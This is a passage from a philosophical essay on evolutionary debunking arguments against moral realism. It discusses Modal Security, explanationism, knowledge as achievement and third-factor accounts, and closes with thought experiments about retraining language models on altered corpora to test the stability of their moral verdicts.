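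### A belief that cannot go wrong

To refute Modal Security, a critic needs a case where evidence undermines a belief that remains safe and sensitive. The case of a man whose computer is stuck on "prime" doesn't qualify, because he could easily have typed a composite number. Clarke-Doane and Baras therefore consider a more extreme case, based on one by the philosopher David Faraci.

Aya uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime. She has good reason to trust it, and all its answers are correct, including that 101 is prime. In every possible world, Aya consults this computer and it gives the same answers. She then learns that it has been producing its answers with a random number generator.

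Aya's belief that 101 is prime seems to be both sensitive and safe. 101 is necessarily prime, so the belief is trivially sensitive. Aya also could not have believed the opposite or gone wrong about a similar number, because the computer doesn't give a false answer in any world. Some philosophers still think she should give up the belief, since the computer wasn't doing any arithmetic.

Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that whether her belief is safe depends on how we describe her method. The method never leads to error if it is "consulting a computer that always gives these answers", but if it is "trusting a random number generator about mathematics", it leads to error very often and her belief is unsafe. People who think she should give up the belief may have the second description in mind.

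They also doubt that the case makes sense. A device that gives the same correct answers in every possible world is hardly random, and we can't make it impossible for Aya to use another method just by stipulating it. If she gets evidence that the answers were random, that is also evidence that they could easily have been false, which is a reason to doubt that her belief is safe. More generally, they argue that if the worlds where someone like Aya goes wrong are close, her belief is unsafe, and if those worlds are distant or don't exist, it is unclear why she should worry about them.

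Klenk gives a less exotic counterexample, in which a princess believes everything in her green book because she loves the color green. Her father can predict which book she will like, and he has ordered mathematicians who never make mistakes to put only true mathematical statements in it. Her beliefs are therefore safe and, since they concern mathematics, trivially sensitive. But Klenk denies that they are knowledge. On the view that knowledge is an achievement, a true belief is knowledge only if the believer's own cognitive ability contributed significantly to getting it right, much as an archer deserves credit for a hit only if it came from skill. The princess's beliefs don't meet this condition, because she contributed little beyond her liking for green.

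Klenk adds the premise that learning you don't know something undermines your belief in it. A defender of Modal Security could answer that you should then give up only the belief that you *know* it. But this would leave you thinking "p, but I don't know whether p", which Klenk considers irrational.

Evolution is supposed to play the king's part in the moral case. It fixes our beliefs, their truth values are fixed because they are necessary, and we deserve no credit for the match between the two. But a princess who learned the whole story would learn that experts had checked every line of her book, which is an excellent reason to keep believing it. Someone who learns that evolution shaped their moral beliefs doesn't learn that anything checked them. The princess is therefore a doubtful example of undermining, and the comparison may understate the debunker's worry. Klenk also leaves open whether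 evolution debunks our moral beliefs, since this depends on how much our own abilities contributed to them.

### Too strong or too weak

Korman and Locke (2023) argue in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking* that the principle faces a dilemma. They call a belief *secure* if it is both safe and sensitive, and they distinguish several versions of the requirement.

| Version | Evidence undermines a belief only if it... | Problem |
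|---|---|---|
| Basic | makes it unjustified to believe that the belief is secure | Too weak to block debunking |
| Rebutting | gives reason to believe that the belief is not secure | Too strong for some clear cases of undermining |
| Iterated | gives reason to believe that the belief is not secure, or that some belief about its security is not secure, and so on upward | Too strong for people who have no such further beliefs |
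| Recursive | gives direct reason to doubt that the belief is secure, or undermines the belief that it is secure | Too weak to block debunking |

The stronger versions fail in the following case. Abe tells Norma that worms are insects. She isn't sure whether to trust him, but she believes it because Ben vouches for him. Then Cas, whom she has overwhelming reason to trust, tells her that Ben is unreliable. Norma should now give up her belief about worms. She has lost her reason to think that the belief is secure, but she has gained no reason to think that it isn't, because Cas said nothing against Abe, who may be perfectly reliable. The iterated version accounts for the case only if Norma has also formed beliefs about the security of her beliefs, which few people do.

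The weaker versions allow for Norma's case, but they also allow for debunking. Suppose Dan believes that promises create obligations. To show that this belief is safe, he would reason that promises create obligations in all nearby worlds, and that he could not easily have believed otherwise. The first claim is itself a moral belief. If learning that moral facts don't explain our moral beliefs undermines those beliefs, it also undermines whatever rests on them, including Dan's belief that he is safe from error. Korman and Locke describe this as defeat that "trickles up". The debunker can meet the basic requirement without any evidence that moral beliefs are unsafe.

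Clarke-Doane and Baras discuss a case like Norma's and adopt the recursive version to deal with it. Korman and Locke reply that defeat that trickles up satisfies its second clause. They suspect that the intended principle requires every chain of undermining to end in a *direct* reason to doubt safety or sensitivity. But suppose Cas had told Norma that somebody who didn't care about the truth had bribed Abe to say what he did. This would undermine her belief, but it would give her reason to doubt the belief's safety or sensitivity only through a doubt about Abe's sincerity. On one natural reading of "direct", the stricter principle wrongly implies that her belief is not undermined.

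Korman and Locke conclude that the two motivations support only the basic version. This removes an obstacle for debunkers but doesn't show that they are right. Defeat can trickle up from Dan's moral belief only if something has already defeated that belief, and debunkers need a separate argument to show that something has.

### Must moral facts help to explain moral beliefs?

That argument comes from *explanationism*, the view that learning that a belief has no suitable explanatory connection with the facts is enough to undermine it. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, support it with a case about Jack, who sees a streak in a cloud chamber, a device that makes particle paths visible. Some Martians have convinced him of their superior intelligence and told him protons cause such streaks. He then learns that they never studied physics and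 chose their answer because they like the sound of the word "proton". A law of Martian psychology makes them like it, so they could not easily have told him anything else.

Jack could argue that his belief is safe because the laws of nature ensure that protons cause such streaks, and Martian psychology ensured that he would believe they do. But this argument assumes the belief in question, and it seems clear that he should give up that belief. A defender of Modal Security can answer as in Aya's case, by describing Jack's method as trusting people who choose their answers by sound, which is unsafe on most questions.

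Korman and Locke propose the following rule, which they call EC*:

*If you think that your belief about some subject neither explains nor is explained by any facts about that subject, you should suspend it.*

The rule refers to facts about the subject because the fact you believe in need not help cause your belief. If you see a fire in the fireplace and infer that smoke is coming out of the chimney, that smoke doesn't explain your belief, but smoke you have seen before does. It is harder to say what counts as the subject. If a belief about tomorrow's sunset is partly about the future, the rule wrongly forbids it, because no future fact explains it. *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke* argues that a narrow reading of the rule is implausible and that non-naturalists can answer a wide one.

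Clarke-Doane and Baras think the explanationist intuition comes from ordinary cases. If you learn that you hallucinated a glass of water, the missing connection between your belief and the facts matters because hallucinations are an unreliable guide to what is on the table. They also argue that an explanation of a belief can be worthless even if it implies that the belief is true. Every explanation implies every logical truth. So if you believe a logical truth because an authority tossed a coin, the explanation of your belief implies that the belief is true, but the belief is still unsafe.

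Bhogal, in *Explanationism vs Modalism in Debunking (and Theory Choice)*, describes this dispute as a standoff, because each side can say that the other has mistaken a symptom of good belief for what makes belief good. Bhogal tries to resolve it with an example that doesn't involve belief. A proton's charge is equal in size and opposite in sign to an electron's. A theory could have one basic law that fixes the proton's charge and another that fixes the electron's, with nothing connecting them. The match could not easily have failed, since the laws guarantee it. If particles have their charges necessarily, the match also trivially passes the analogue of sensitivity. Yet the unexplained match still seems a serious reason to doubt the theory.

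By the same reasoning, an unexplained match between our beliefs and non-natural moral facts is a reason to doubt either that such facts exist or that our moral beliefs generally match them. This is probably the explanationist's best argument, because it avoids the dispute over how to describe a method. But Bhogal does not claim that it undermines any particular moral belief, and grants that a defender of Modal Security might find a relevant difference between a match between two necessary facts and one between necessary truths and contingent beliefs.

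### Third-factor accounts

Some realists try to explain the match between moral beliefs and moral facts without claiming that the facts cause anything. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) calls his explanation a pre-established harmony, in which a "third factor" helps explain both the beliefs and the facts. Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection favors creatures who believe that they should do what helps them survive, such as feeding their children. The third factor here is that feeding children promotes survival, which helps explain both why people believe it is good and why it *is* good.

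In Erik Wielenberg's version, the mental capacities that lead people to believe they have rights also give them those rights. Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* relies instead on the claim that pleasure is good.

Each account starts from a moral claim of the kind that debunkers question. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Moral Relativism*, Korman and Locke state the charge that third-factor theorists "seem to unabashedly beg the question". In their 2020 paper, however, they reject the usual forms of this charge. If we could never rely on a belief that somebody disputes, meeting one thorough sceptic would leave us with no beliefs to rely on. Requiring independent evidence of reliability would also lead to the general scepticism that Vavova warns against.

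Their own objection is that third-factor theorists have admitted that moral facts don't explain moral beliefs, and that this admission already undermines the theorists' starting point. A common cause doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Jack learns that someone has just fired a proton through the chamber. He infers, without looking, that there is a streak. The proton explains both the streak and his belief in it, but he still relies on what the Martians told him, so he should still suspend judgment.

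Darwin's imaginary bee-people raise a similar problem. A bee philosopher could assume that the hive's success is good, note that selection favors beliefs that promote it, and conclude that bees are reliable about morality. If killing their brothers helped the hive, that would explain why bees approve of it and, on their premise, why it is right. The argument's form can't show whether humans or bees started from the right premise. A third-factor theorist can accept this and say that we are entitled to start from ours, as we are with perception, unless the debunker gives us a specific reason not to.

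### Reading a finished experiment

Suppose the verdict on torture never flips in 299 runs, while a verdict on assisted dying flips in 40% of them. Suppose also that both sides agree the altered corpora are close to the original.

| View | Flips in 40% of runs | No flips in 299 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Modal Security | A reason to doubt that the verdict is safe, which may undermine it | Removes one ground for doubt |
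| Explanationism | Does not settle whether moral facts explain the verdict | Does not settle it either |
| Knowledge as achievement | Raises the question of whether skill or accident produced the verdict | Leaves open whether the source of the stability deserves any credit |
| Third-factor accounts | The third factor does not reliably produce this verdict | Fits the account, if its moral premise is true |

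The experiment is most useful to a defender of Modal Security. Harman's Thesis alone gives no reason to think we could easily have believed something else, but a 40% flip rate does. If the rate is 0%, the defender can say that the debunker has lost one way of challenging the verdict. Korman and Locke would answer that the low rate shows only that the verdict is safe if true, and that the debunker has taken away our reason for thinking it true.

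An invented robbery shows why an explanationist can't settle the question from either rate. Suppose 1,010 documents in a corpus name the real thief, because witnesses saw him, and 1,000 repeat a false rumor. A model that adopts the majority's answer will name the right man, and his guilt helps explain why. But the flip rate is high, because if we draw a new sample of 2,010 such documents, the majority will switch to the rumor about 40% of the time. Now suppose that in another town every document names the real thief, but only because the writers were prejudiced against his family. The flip rate is zero, since no resampling will change the answer, even though his guilt did nothing to produce it.

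For Klenk, a low flip rate could even be part of the problem. If some outside pressure holds a verdict in place whatever the writers' abilities, the verdict resembles the contents of the green book. But it may be an achievement if it is stable because many writers thought carefully and reached the same conclusion. The models would be equally stable in both cases, so the experimenter would have to study how the writers formed their views to tell the cases apart.

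### Could an altered corpus test whether moral facts explain verdicts?

The answer depends on what moral facts are. Korman and Locke allow that a realist can escape their argument by identifying moral facts with the natural facts that explain our moral beliefs. An experiment could then test part of the explanation. Suppose some naturalists think wrongness is causing pointless suffering, while others think it is breaking rules that sustain cooperation. A researcher could invent a village where people sometimes take water from the well out of turn. She could then write four sets of documents about it, one for each combination of whether taking water out of turn makes others suffer and whether it breaks a rule that the villagers' cooperation depends on.

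If the retrained models condemn the act whenever it causes suffering, whether or not it breaks the rule, suffering explains their verdicts about the village. As with tolwort, a naturalist who identifies wrongness with pointless suffering can say that the models track wrongness, but a rival who identifies it with breaking cooperative rules has to deny this. The experiment can't decide between them, because they disagree only about which of the influences on the models is wrongness.

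It also tests only how models respond to text. A researcher could test whether suffering influenced the people who wrote a real corpus by comparing writers who had visited debtors' prisons with similar writers who had not. If the visitors condemned the prisons more often, this would be some evidence that what they saw explains their opinion, though a historian could make the comparison without training any model. Another problem, as Korman and Locke observe, is that naturalist reductions tend to have very counterintuitive moral implications. If wrongness were nothing more than causing pointless suffering, for instance, a betrayal that nobody ever discovered or suffered from would not be wrong.

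No altered corpus could test a debunking argument against non-naturalist realism. Every change a researcher can make to a text is a natural change, such as different words, different reported events or different authors. If the model's verdict then changes, the natural change is enough to explain it. The researcher also cannot vary the moral facts alone, because they supervene on natural facts. Some non-naturalists claim that people grasp moral facts through a kind of rational insight, which would give those facts a role in explaining what people write. But a writer with such insight could produce the same page as a writer with a deeply ingrained habit, and a model trained on that page would learn the same thing in either case.

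In *No need to get up from the armchair*, Baras (2020) similarly argues that philosophers can assess insensitivity-based debunking arguments against robust realism without empirical research, although these arguments seem to require research into what our moral beliefs respond to.
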